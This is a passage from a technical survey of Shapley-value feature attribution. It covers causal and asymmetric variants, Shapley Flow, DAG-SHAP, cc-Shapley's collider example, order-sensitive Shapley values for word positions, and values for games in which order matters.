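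$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_{S \cup i})] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)].$$

For a model that adds the gene and disease values, the gene gets 1.25, of which 1 is direct and 0.25 indirect. The disease state gets 1.75, all of it direct. Filling in features independently produces only direct effects.

### How causal Shapley values differ from ASVs

An analyst can choose the orders and the filling-in rule separately, and so can combine a causes-first order with filling-in by intervention. Without hidden common causes, this combination gives the same credit as an ASV with conditional filling-in. When causes always enter first, no effect is known while its cause is absent, so observing the known features and setting them give the same distribution for the absent ones.

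A hidden common cause changes this. Heskes and colleagues use the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, whose causal relation is open to debate. Suppose these two conditions have the same averages, correlation and values as the gene and the disease state, and that a model uses only sleep apnoea. Four causal structures fit the data equally well, but obesity's causal Shapley value depends on which one is assumed.

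| Causal story | Causal Shapley value of obesity | ASV of obesity |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity influences sleep apnoea | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sleep apnoea influences obesity | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden cause influences both | 0 | 0.25 |
| Each influences the other | 0.25 | 0.25 |

ASVs are the same for the last two stories because there is no reason in either to prefer one feature order. In the hidden-cause story, they assign credit to obesity, although changing it would affect neither sleep apnoea nor the prediction.

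Heskes and colleagues also show that ASVs can jump when the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength to the graph. Suppose a network outputs 1 if two independent fair coins land differently, as they do here. Without an arrow, each coin's ASV is 0.25. If the analyst adds a zero-strength arrow from coin 1 to coin 2, the ASVs become 0 and 0.5, but the causal Shapley values stay at 0.25. They also found this jump in neural networks they trained on small simulated data sets.

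Heskes and colleagues' main real-world example is a decision-tree model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, both days at about 13°C, which is cool for October and warm for December. Independent filling-in gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, crediting mostly temperature. ASVs gave most of the credit to the season, and causal Shapley values credited both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the last explanation the most natural, but they didn't test it on users. They also cite research suggesting that people tend to credit the root cause when events unfold in time, which would favour ASVs.

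### Shapley Flow: giving credit to arrows

Dividing the gene's indirect effect between two features hides the route it took. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, avoid this by giving credit to the arrows of the causal graph, including those that lead into the model. They compare the input with a background input:

1. Start with every feature at its background value.
2. Follow one path of arrows from a source to the model's output, passing the actual values along it.
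3. Credit the change in output to every arrow on that path.
4. Do the same for the remaining paths, finishing each before starting the next.
5. Average over the path orders that this procedure allows.

If $\Pi$ is the set of allowed path orders, and $\nu$ is the output after the listed paths have carried their values, the credit for arrow $e$ is

$$\phi(e) = \sum_{p \ni e} \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \left[\nu(\text{paths up to and including } p) - \nu(\text{paths before } p)\right].$$

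In the model that adds the gene and disease values, the background is zero for both. The patient's disease value of 2 consists of 0.5 from the gene and 1.5 from other causes.

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Gene → model | 1 |
| Gene → disease state | 0.5 |
| Other causes → disease state | 1.5 |
| Disease state → model | 2 |

The diagram contains both the explanation from independent filling-in and the one from ASVs with the gene first. The two arrows into the model have credits of 1 and 2, which match independent filling-in. The arrows leaving the gene have a total credit of 1.5, and the other causes also have 1.5, which match the ASVs. Wang and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies versions of the Shapley axioms and gives an arrow the same credit wherever the analyst draws the boundary between the model and the world.

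They applied it to a survival model for 9,932 people in a US nutrition survey. One example compared a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old. Age should raise the predicted risk, and it did with independent filling-in (0.1) and ASVs (0.16). Conditional filling-in gave age −0.26, as if it were protective. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so when magnesium was added first, adding the true age lowered the predicted risk. Age affects magnesium, so observing the magnesium level gave information about age, which setting the level would not do.

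In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that Shapley Flow doesn't give each feature a share of one total. In the example above, the credits on the arrows leaving the gene and the disease state add up to 3.5, although the total to divide is only 3. They also object that Shapley Flow gives no credit for a feature's own variation, but this applies only to graphs that leave out the "other causes" arrows, which Wang and colleagues included in their experiments.

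The DAG-SHAP paper argues that ASVs give a cause no credit for combining with its effect, because the cause always enters first. DAG-SHAP instead treats each arrow in the causal graph as a player, which can enter only after the arrows that lead into its source. A feature's credit is the sum of its outgoing arrows' credits. In the two-coin game where both coins must show 1, with a zero-strength arrow from coin 1 to coin 2, the ASVs are 0.25 and 0.5. DAG-SHAP gives about 0.33 and 0.42, which is closer to the equal split of 0.375 each, but the arrow still changes the credit despite having no effect.

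On simulated data with four features, DAG-SHAP's average error for a neural network was 6.8, compared with 19.8 for independent filling-in, 58.8 for causal Shapley values and 78.9 for ASVs. This is weak evidence about which method is best, because Sun and colleagues built the reference answer by splitting features into one copy per arrow, which is close to how DAG-SHAP is defined.

### The breakfast example

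In all these examples, the features influence the outcome or at least come before it. Medical tests work the other way round, because the disease causes the test result. Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe show in *cc-Shapley* how this can mislead anyone who reads Shapley values as facts about the disease.

A patient takes a glucose test for diabetes but has eaten breakfast. The measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,$$

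where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes regardless of what they eat. The probability of diabetes given both measurements is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) = \text{sigmoid}\left(0.4\,(G - 0.4C - 109.3)\right).$$

The formula subtracts the glucose due to breakfast and compares the rest with a threshold. At a glucose level of 135, the probability of diabetes is 0.999 after an intake of 20, 0.66 after 60 and 0.003 after 100.

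For the patient with an intake of 100, the baseline is 0.15. Knowing only the intake leaves the value at 0.15, knowing only the glucose level raises it to 0.369, and knowing both lowers it to 0.003.

| | Credit to carbohydrates | Credit to glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrates enter first | 0 | −0.147 |
| Glucose enters first | −0.366 | 0.219 |
| Shapley value | −0.183 | 0.036 |
| cc-Shapley value | 0 | 0.036 |

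In this example, a large breakfast and diabetes are independent, so the −0.183 does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. The two become linked only once the glucose level is known, because both raise it. If breakfast explains a high reading, there is less reason to suspect diabetes. Statisticians call a common effect like glucose a collider, and the resulting link collider bias.

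Martin and Haufe remove the bias by setting the features that have already entered, which they call the context, while still observing the feature that enters next. The contribution of feature $j$ to coalition $S$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S)],$$

and the usual Shapley weights average these contributions. Imagine that a doctor brings the patient's glucose to 135 with an infusion. The reading then carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, so learning what the patient ate doesn't change the probability of diabetes. Setting the carbohydrate intake gives the same result as observing it, because nothing in the example influences it, so glucose keeps its credit of 0.036.

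The cc-Shapley values no longer satisfy efficiency, because they add up to 0.036, whereas the prediction differs from the baseline by −0.147. They therefore measure each feature's relevance but don't divide up the prediction.

A simpler remedy would be to score each feature alone, but this misses features that matter only in combination, such as the two coins in the game that pays 1 when they differ. (Martin and Haufe's own example, the product of two independent variables that are each 0 or 1, doesn't work, because it is the game in which both coins must show 1, and there each coin does score something alone.)

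### Tests on simulated and protein data

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and an outcome. They compared one feature's regression coefficient on its own with its coefficient once a second feature was known. Where the second feature acted almost entirely as a common effect, observing it usually changed the coefficient substantially, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm was able to recover the causal graphs from the data because the relations were linear and the noise was not normally distributed.

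In a simulated example, a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values gave a high BMI negative credit. The cc-Shapley value of BMI equals its importance when considered alone, so a BMI of 35 gets about 0.14, the difference between its 27% diabetes risk and the 13% average.

The real-data test used measurements of eight proteins in cells, with the level of one, PKA, as the outcome. Martin and Haufe fitted a simulator to the measurements using a published causal graph, then calculated ordinary Shapley and cc-Shapley values on 10,000 simulated cells. Another protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This evidence is limited because the values came from simulated cells. Nobody knows the correct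 credit for PKC either, so Martin and Haufe could only compare the results with PKC's importance when considered by itself.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

ASVs avoid the bias in the breakfast example. Carbohydrates enter before glucose and get zero, and glucose gets the whole −0.147. But Martin and Haufe find that ASVs treat the same causal chain differently depending on which end is the outcome.

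Suppose infection causes fever only through inflammation. If a model predicts fever from the other two, the causes-first rule adds infection before inflammation, so infection gets credit for all the information it provides about fever. If a model instead predicts infection from inflammation and fever, the rule adds inflammation first. Fever then adds no information and gets zero credit, even though it is a sign of infection. In this example, the rule credits the feature farthest from the target when that feature is a cause of the target, but not when it is an effect.

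In both cases, cc-Shapley gives the far feature half the importance it would have alone, because it gets full credit when it enters first and none once someone has set the level of inflammation. The criticism applies to the causes-first rule, not to ASVs in general, since an analyst could choose another order for predicting causes. But that again leaves the choice of order to the analyst.

### Explaining the model or the world

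Causal Shapley values give carbohydrates even more negative credit than ordinary Shapley values do, about −0.28 for the patient above. Setting glucose to 135 while intake varies as usual gives an average model output of 0.56. Also setting intake to the patient's actual value lowers the output to 0.003. Martin and Haufe call this negative relevance false.

The negative credit for breakfast correctly describes the model, which lowers its risk estimate when the patient has eaten more, even though eating more does not lower the risk of diabetes. A model that ignored breakfast would put this patient's risk at 0.37. A doctor would also lower the estimate to account for breakfast, so for someone testing conceptual soundness, the negative credit is evidence that the model reasons well. cc-Shapley gives breakfast zero credit, which would hide this evidence.

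The definition of cc-Shapley refers to the real outcome $Y$, not to any particular network, so two networks that predict diabetes in completely different ways have the same cc-Shapley values. Martin and Haufe chose this definition to describe the process behind the data.

An explanation of the world can describe a feature's causal effect on an outcome or its usefulness for predicting that outcome. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally relevant only if setting it to different values changes the distribution of the outcome. By that definition, neither glucose nor breakfast is causally relevant to diabetes in the example, though a doctor would want to know both. A related method, do-Shapley, measures how setting features affects the real outcome, so it gives both zero.

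### When the causal graph is wrong

All these methods depend on causal assumptions that the data may not be able to confirm. Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, and Wang and colleagues call the one they drew for the nutrition survey an oversimplification. Causal Shapley values require only that the analyst sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence links the features within each group. For cc-Shapley, Martin and Haufe assume that the graph includes every common cause. *Shapley Sets* (2023) calls the need for causal knowledge a major obstacle to adopting such methods.

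A wrong arrow in the causal graph can bring back the error that a method was meant to remove. Suppose an analyst wrongly believes that glucose and carbohydrates both cause diabetes. Setting glucose then no longer cuts the link between breakfast and diabetes, and the cc-Shapley value of carbohydrates for the patient above changes from 0 to −0.28. The predictions would be as accurate as before, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

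Software can try to learn the graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with the PC algorithm, which tests whether features become independent once others are known. These tests can't determine the direction of every arrow. With only two linked features, for example, they can't show which one influences the other. The algorithm that Martin and Haufe used can, but only if its assumptions about linearity and noise hold.

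An approximate graph may still be better than none if the aim is to find causes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal graph to a faster attribution method, which follows the model's output as the input moves gradually from a baseline to its actual values. On simulated data with a known graph, this causal version matched the accuracy of causal Shapley values and cut the running time from hours to minutes. On real cells treated with interferon, a protein that triggers immune defences, it used only an approximate graph of which genes regulate which, but still identified the regulators behind the cells' response better than two methods that use no graph.

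## Order-sensitive Shapley values: separate credit for a word and its position

Neither asymmetric nor causal Shapley values move a feature to another place in the input. In "dog bites man", the credit for "dog" therefore still mixes the word with its position. In 2022, Lu and Datta separated the two by making each word's position a player in its own right. They call the result an order-sensitive Shapley value, or OSV. (Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, describe their own method as the first to separate value from position, as far as they know, but OSV came three years earlier.)

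### Two players for each word

A sequence of $n$ words becomes a game with $2n$ players. Each word has an occurrence feature, which stands for the word being present, and an order feature, which stands for the word being in its original place. A coalition can contain either one without the other. For "dog bites man", which has six players, one evaluation of the value function goes like this:

1. Choose a coalition. Suppose that the words "dog" and "man" and the position of "dog" are known. The word "bites" and the other two positions are absent.
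2. Shuffle the words whose positions are absent. "Dog" stays first, and the other two either keep their places or swap, which gives "dog bites man" or "dog man bites".
3. Replace the absent words wherever they have landed. With a blank for the mask token, this gives "dog ___ man" or "dog man ___".
4. Run the model on both and average the outputs. The average is $v(S)$.

If the position of "man" now joins the coalition, one place is left for the missing verb, so the model receives only "dog ___ man". The resulting change in the average output is the marginal contribution of the position of "man".

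In symbols, let $S_x$ be the known words and $S_z$ the known positions. The value of the coalition is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(\cdot \mid S_z)}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g(\cdot \mid S_x)}\left[f(x \text{ arranged in order } z)\right],$$

where $q$ is the rule for shuffling and $g$ is the rule for filling in. The credit for each player is then its ordinary Shapley value in this game of $2n$ players.

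OSV therefore satisfies the same axioms as an ordinary Shapley value, and the credits of all the words and positions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. If a model ignores word order, shuffling never changes its output, so the order features are null players and get zero credit. They also get zero credit if the analyst treats every position as always known, and the words' credits then equal their ordinary Shapley values.

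The rule for shuffling words and the rule for filling in absent ones are separate choices. Lu and Datta point out that every input OSV uses is a rearrangement of one the ordinary calculation could use. An analyst could therefore add order features to any filling-in rule, or even to another explanation method such as LIME. Lu and Datta fill in absent words independently because they want to explain the model rather than the data.

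### Absolute position and relative order

A word's position can mean its number in the sentence, such as third, or which word it directly follows. Lu and Datta define one kind of shuffle for each meaning. For example, all four words in the sequence (a, b, c, d) might be known, but only the positions of a and b.

| Shuffle | Possible arrangements, all equally likely |
|---|---|
| Absolute position | abcd, abdc |
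| Relative order | abcd, abdc, cabd, dabc, cdab, dcab |

In the absolute version, a and b stay in place while the other words swap positions. In the relative version, a and b can move together along the sequence, keeping the same distance between them, but they can't wrap around from the end to the beginning.

The difference affects which positions can receive credit. In the absolute version, the last position to enter never adds anything, because only one place is left for it. The same is true of the first position to enter in the relative version, because a single word has no relative order to preserve.

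The relative version doesn't remove absolute position altogether. If the first and last positions are both known, the group can't slide, so the two versions give the same arrangements.

Lu and Datta suggest the relative version for language, where a phrase can usually move without changing its meaning, and the absolute version for data with a meaningful starting point, such as a time series. Comparing the two can also reveal that a model relies on a word's absolute position when it should not, and they make this comparison in one of their language tests.

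### A two-word example

Suppose a model outputs 1 only for the sequence (a, b), and outputs 0 if the words are swapped or either is missing. On this input, it is as sensitive to order as a model can be, so one might expect the positions to get a large share of the credit.

When both words are known, the value of a coalition depends only on how many positions are known.

| Positions known | Absolute position | Relative order |
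|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When neither position is known, the shuffle restores the original sequence half the time, so the value is already 0.5. In the absolute version, knowing one position determines the other and raises the value to 1.

The four players can enter in 24 orders. In the absolute version, the position of a adds something only if it enters after both words and before the position of b. This happens in two of the 24 orders, and the position then adds 0.5, so its credit is $2/24 \times 0.5 = 1/24$. The position of b gets the same, and the two words share the remaining 22/24. In the relative version, a position adds 0.5 if it enters last, which happens in six orders, so its credit is $6/24 \times 0.5 = 1/8$.

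| Model | Shuffle | Each word | Each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only (a, b) | Absolute position | 11/24 | 1/24 |
| Accepts only (a, b) | Relative order | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Accepts both words in any order | Either | 1/2 | 0 |

The last model is a bag-of-words model, so its output depends only on which words are present. In the absolute version, it gives 1/2 to a word and 0 to its position, close to the 11/24 and 1/24 for the fully order-sensitive model. The 0 reflects that the bag-of-words model ignores order, but the small 1/24 does not mean that the order-sensitive model makes little use of it.

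This changes little for longer sequences. Suppose the model accepts only one exact sentence of $n$ words and outputs 0 if any word is missing or misplaced. In the absolute version, the positions' total share of the credit is as follows.

| Number of words | 2 | 4 | 8 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for all positions together | 8% | 13% | 16% | 18% |

The positions' share stays low because the output can't rise above 0 until the last word enters, and that word gets credit for whatever value the coalition has at that point. In half of all orders of entry, the last player is a word, so every position is already known and the word gets all the credit. In at least another quarter, one position is still unknown when the last word enters, but the others determine it, so the word again gets all the credit. The positions therefore get at most a quarter of the credit. Shuffles that happen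 to restore the sentence reduce their share further, to a limit of $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{e}$, or about 17.6%.

### Should positions dominate in an order-sensitive model?

Lu and Datta reach a different conclusion. They describe a "completely order-sensitive" model, which outputs a constant whenever at least one position is unknown, and say that the order features should dominate its explanation.

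No model that responds to its input can meet this condition under either shuffle, because some shuffles restore the original sequence and the model then gives its normal output. In the absolute version, if only one position is unknown, the other positions determine it. The condition describes an idealized calculation in which a shuffle always breaks the sentence.

Even in that idealized calculation, the remark is only partly right. A word now adds something only if all $n$ positions have entered before it. If $s$ other words have entered too, the weight of its contribution is its weight in the ordinary Shapley formula multiplied by

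$$p(s) = \frac{n!\,(n+s)!}{s!\,(2n)!}.$$

The paper prints a different factor,

$$\frac{n!\,(2n-s-1)!}{(n-s-1)!\,(2n)!},$$

which doesn't follow from the line before it. The printed version has $s$ and $n-1-s$ the wrong way round. As a result, it gives the first word to enter the factor that belongs to the last, and vice versa.

The mistake matters because Lu and Datta base their conclusion on this factor becoming extremely small for long sequences. With eight words, the correct factor is about 0.00008 for the first word to enter. For the last word it is 1/2, however long the sequence is. Whether the positions dominate therefore depends on whether the words contribute early or late.

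The interactions from the first section show what happens in each case. When a group of players can earn something only by acting together, its members share it equally.

- If the words contribute additively, each contribution needs one word and all $n$ positions. The word gets $1/(n+1)$ of it and the positions get $n/(n+1)$. With eight words, the positions get 89% of the credit.
- If all the words are needed jointly, the group has $2n$ members, and the positions get exactly half, whatever the length.
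- If any one word is enough, the positions get nearly everything. With eight words, they get all but one part in 12,870.

With the printed factor, the words in the second case would get one part in 12,870 instead of half. But the model in that case accepts only one exact sentence, so it is clearly not the least order-sensitive of the three.

The formula for the positions' own credit has a similar mistake. It requires the factorial of −1 when all the words are known, which is undefined. The correct weight is

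$$\frac{(n+s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{(2n)!},$$

where $s$ is the number of words known when the position enters. For the complete set of words, this is $1/(2n)$. These mistakes concern only the idealized model. They don't affect the definition of OSV.

The share of credit that OSV gives to positions doesn't measure how order-sensitive a model is, because it also depends on how the words combine and on which shuffle the analyst chose. It is safer to compare several models on the same sentences with the same shuffle.

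A position can get zero credit even when the model's output depends on word order. Suppose a model outputs 1 for (a, b) and for a blank followed by a, and 0 for everything else. When both words are known, fixing the positions raises the value from 0.5 to 1. When a is the only known word, fixing the positions lowers the value from 0.5 to 0. In the absolute version, these two changes have equal weight and cancel, so both positions get zero credit, although the model accepts (a, b) and rejects (b, a). But if a position gets credit that sampling error can't explain, the model's output must depend on the input order.

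### Three ways to look for duplicates

People rarely know the correct attributions for a real language model, so Lu and Datta first tested OSV on artificial tasks where they could work out what the answer should be. The inputs were sequences of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 200. They trained networks to detect one of three things:

1. the sequence begins with a duplicate, as in 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7
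2. two neighbouring symbols anywhere in the sequence are the same
3. any two symbols in the sequence are the same

For each task, they trained five LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, and five small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network had a different random starting point. Each task had 400,000 sequences, with 1% reserved for testing. All of the networks were at least 98% accurate.

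They then explained the networks' outputs on 1,000 sequences that begin with a duplicate, which makes each one a positive example for all three tasks. The networks classified nearly all of them correctly. But the reasons should differ, because the first task requires the two matching symbols to be at the start, the second requires them to be next to each other, and the third allows them anywhere.

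The explanations are global, crediting each feature with its effect on the average difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. Random symbols replace absent ones. The table shows which features received credit.

| What the network detects | Ordinary Shapley values | OSV positions, absolute | OSV positions, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate at the start | First two symbols | First two | All eight |
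| Neighbouring duplicate | First two symbols | First two | First two |
| Any duplicate | First two symbols | None | None |

Ordinary Shapley values are identical for all three networks, so they can't show which rule a network has learned. Order-sensitive Shapley values (OSV) give the same credit to the two symbols themselves, but the credit they give to the symbols' positions differs between networks. The absolute version separates the third network from the other two, and the relative version also separates the first from the second.

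For the first network, the credit spreads over all eight positions because the known symbols slide as a group in the relative version, and any slide moves the duplicate away from the start. The more positions are known, the less room the group has to slide, so even the positions of unrelated symbols help keep the duplicate in place.

Lu and Datta also compared the attributions with a list of correct answers. For the first network, the list has a 1 for each of the first two symbols and their positions, and a 0 for each of the other twelve features. The table gives the average correlation across the three tasks.

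| Method | LSTM, all 16 features | Transformer, all 16 features | Transformer, 8 symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, absolute position | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| OSV, relative order | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Saliency | – | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | – | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients, shuffled baseline | – | 0.12 | 0.52 |

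The score of 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values comes almost entirely from the scoring rule, which counts their missing position credits as zeros. Perfectly estimated values would have a correlation of 0.65 on each of the first two tasks and 1 on the third, which averages 0.77. The comparison confirms that the ordinary method gives positions no credit, which was already clear from its definition.

OSV's reported score is slightly higher than its definition implies. For a perfect detector of duplicates at the start, an exact calculation with the absolute version gives each of the two matching symbols 0.33 of the credit, each of their positions 0.10, and each of the other six positions 0.02. The other positions get some credit because fixing them leaves fewer places for the matching symbols to land. These values correlate at 0.84 with the list of correct answers, so the average would be at most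 0.95, even with perfect scores on the other two tasks. The study's software may therefore shuffle a little differently from the printed definition. This doesn't affect the main result, because positions get zero credit under any shuffle when a network detects duplicates anywhere.

### Comparison with gradient methods

Gradient methods are a natural alternative because they are fast and many Transformers store words and positions separately. These models have one list of numbers for each word and another, called a position embedding, for each place in the sequence, and they add the two together. An analyst can therefore calculate credit for each list. Saliency measures how fast the output changes when the numbers change slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these rates of change along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

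Both did poorly in the duplicate tests, and Lu and Datta suggest several reasons. Slightly changing a position embedding doesn't remove the information about order. An all-zero baseline doesn't correspond to any position in the sequence, and neither do most points along the path. They also tried baselines with randomly shuffled positions, but the average over shuffles converged slowly. An LSTM has no position embeddings, so these methods can't credit its positions.

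However, the results don't show that position embeddings were the main problem. The gradient methods also did badly on the eight symbols alone, where OSV and ordinary Shapley values scored 0.99. The gradient methods' scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.6.

Many newer language models, including the Llama family, have no position embeddings in the input. They encode position inside each layer, by rotating the lists of numbers that the model uses to compare words. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, give credit to these rotations as well. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides the credit among the parts of each layer in turn until it reaches the input. Earlier versions for Transformers gave none to the position encodings, so the share that belonged to position was lost. Where a model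 adds a position embedding $P_i$ to a word embedding $E_i$, the new rule gives the position

$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon},$$

where $R(z_i)$ is the credit that has reached the sum of the two, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For rotations, they collect the position credit separately in every layer.

Bakish and colleagues tested the method by masking words in order of their credit and tracking the effect on the model's output. For a Llama 2 model that classifies film reviews, adding position credit lowered the error on one test from 7.6 to 6.5. Position credit alone had an error of 6.8, which was better than the older method's word credit, but position credit did slightly worse on another measure.

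This method takes about as long as a single backward pass through the network, so it is far faster than OSV. But the tests mask words without moving them, so they show that the position credit helps find which words matter but don't test whether it measures how much their order matters. The final score for each word also combines the two kinds of credit, which OSV was designed to separate.

### The cost of the extra players

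For the LSTM, OSV needed about 2,400 evaluations per sequence, compared with 330 for ordinary Shapley values. The Transformer figures were similar. Lu and Datta used SAGE, a sampling method for global explanations that Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). It adds features in random orders, moving from one example to the next, so it doesn't have to explain each example accurately on its own. Like *permshap*, it stops once the largest standard error is a small enough fraction of the range of credits. Covert and colleagues give 1% as an example, and Lu and Datta used 0.5%.

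Lu and Datta write that the increase of less than eightfold agrees with a theorem in the SAGE paper. But that theorem only shows that the variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, not how the amount of computation grows with the number of features. A simpler explanation is that OSV has twice as many players, which doubles the evaluations in each order of entry, and that Lu and Datta drew four shuffles for each coalition. Together, these would make the calculation take eight times as long for the same number of orders.

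Explaining all the short sentences built from one template in the language tests took around five minutes on a graphics processor. Long documents would be much harder to explain, for the reasons given in the section on sampling.

### The objection that shuffled sentences are unnatural

Only two of the 60 distinct arrangements of the words in "The chef chopped the onion" are ordinary sentences, the original and "the onion chopped the chef". OSV therefore bases a position's credit mostly on word sequences that nobody would write, and a model's outputs for those may not reveal much about how it handles normal language.

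Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, object that SHAP and similar methods for tables test the model on impossible rows, such as one for a retired child, just as independent filling-in does. They propose keeping the new rows close to the data, for example by shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict. This seems hard to do with word order, because moving a word by even one place can turn a sentence into nonsense.

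Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that if a trained model's output falls when someone removes a word, the removal caused the fall. But they object that people expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data. If the model never saw inputs of this kind during training, its response depends partly on its random initial weights and on other choices its designers made. For example, a model trained to rate single words as positive or negative has never seen a mask token. An explanation that replaces the word with a mask therefore compares the model's output for the word with an output that no training example shaped.

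Hase and colleagues recommend training the model on such inputs. They add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words, and report that accuracy falls by just 0.7 percentage points on average across six data sets. This works for missing words but not for shuffled ones, because training on shuffled copies would change the property that OSV is supposed to measure. The model would learn that order doesn't matter if the copies kept their original labels, and that it matters a great deal if they got a neutral label.

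Lu and Datta reply that they use unnatural sequences deliberately, to learn how the model encodes order rather than which sentences are likely. They add that a reasonable response to a shuffled sentence depends on the task. Most people would still call "film the good very is" a positive review, so a sentiment model can do the same without being wrong. A model that predicts missing words should be more sensitive to order, and they report that the results of their language tests are consistent with this.

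The reply is convincing when a position gets little credit because shuffling hardly changes the output. In that case the model treats the scrambled and normal sentences alike, whatever the reason. The reply is less convincing when a position gets a lot of credit, because OSV can't distinguish a model that uses the sentence's grammar from one whose output becomes erratic on nonsense input. The duplicate tests don't help, because any sequence of symbols is a normal input for those tasks.

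One alternative is to rearrange words only in ways that leave a grammatical sentence. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, swapped subjects and objects, producing sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". They trained small classifiers to read from the internal layers of BERT and GPT-2 whether a noun was a subject or an object. In the later layers, the classifiers were usually right for both the original and the swapped sentences, which contained the same words. But when the researchers scrambled the sentences locally, moving no word more than two places, the classifiers did no better than chance on nouns in unusual roles.

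The experiment also gives another reason to interpret a small order credit cautiously. In most sentences, a reader can tell from the words alone who did what. Given "chef", "chopped" and "onion", for example, the reader knows that the chef did the chopping. A model may therefore reach the right answer from a scrambled sentence even if it can use word order when necessary. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models, which often explain a scrambled expression correctly but fail to restore its exact order. To test whether a model can use word order, an analyst should therefore apply OSV to sentences whose meaning depends on it. Swapping two nouns is a more direct test and keeps the grammar natural, but it covers only the chosen pair and doesn't divide the credit among all the words and positions.

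## OrdShap: importance of a feature at every position in a sequence

OSV gives a word a score for being in its original position, but no separate scores for the other positions it could have taken. Someone studying a patient's record may want those scores, for example to see whether a blood test would have mattered more if it had come later. OrdShap, which Hill and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, calculates a feature's importance at every position. It builds on a branch of game theory in which a group's value depends on the order of its members.

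### Games in which order matters

*Implementation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* (Michalak and Rahwan, 2014) gives the example of several universities that jointly invite a foreign expert. The cost of the trip depends on which universities take part and the order of the visits. A game of this kind has a worth $\omega(T)$ for every ordered group $T$. Three players can form 15 ordered groups, compared with 7 unordered ones.

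*The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form* (Nowak and Radzik, 1994) extends the Shapley value to games whose payoff depends on the order of the players. Each new player joins at the end of the line, so the order of entry is also the order within the group. This gives odd results for text. Suppose a model outputs 1 for "dog bites man" and 0 for any other arrangement or any incomplete sentence. The amount to divide among the words is the average output over the six arrangements, which is 1/6. "Man" gets all of it, because no other word can complete the sentence by joining last. "Dog" and "bites" get nothing, although the sentence needs them.

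Sanchez and Bergantiños (1997), in *On values for generalized characteristic functions*, instead let the newcomer join at any place in the line, with every place equally likely. If $\sigma_{+i,k}$ is the arrangement $\sigma$ with player $i$ inserted at place $k$, and $\Pi(S)$ is the set of all arrangements of $S$, their value (the SB value) is

$$\phi_i^{SB}(\omega) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{(n-|S|-1)!}{n!\,(|S|+1)} \sum_{\sigma \in \Pi(S)} \sum_{k=1}^{|S|+1} \left[\omega(\sigma_{+i,k}) - \omega(\sigma)\right].$$

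Each word in the example now gets 1/18. The SB value is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which adapt Shapley's to ordered groups:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the average worth of the full group over all its $n!$ arrangements.
- Symmetry: two players get the same if either could take the other's place in any ordered group without changing its worth.
- Null player: a player who never changes the worth, wherever they join, gets nothing.
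- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, so are its values.

Under Nowak and Radzik's null-player axiom, a player is null if it adds nothing when placed last, so "dog" is a null player. This axiom is strong enough that their uniqueness proof needs no separate symmetry axiom. Feng, Driessen and Still, in *Consistency to the Values for Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*, consider Sanchez and Bergantiños's axioms fairer because those axioms take every place into account.

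A simpler way to calculate the SB value is to average the worth of each group over its arrangements, which gives an ordinary game without order, and take the Shapley value of that game. For "dog bites man", the full group averages 1/6 and every smaller group averages zero, so the three words share 1/6 equally. According to Hill and colleagues, researchers had used the SB value to rank members of networks and rate basketball players, but not to explain models.

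### PoSHAP: averages by position across a data set

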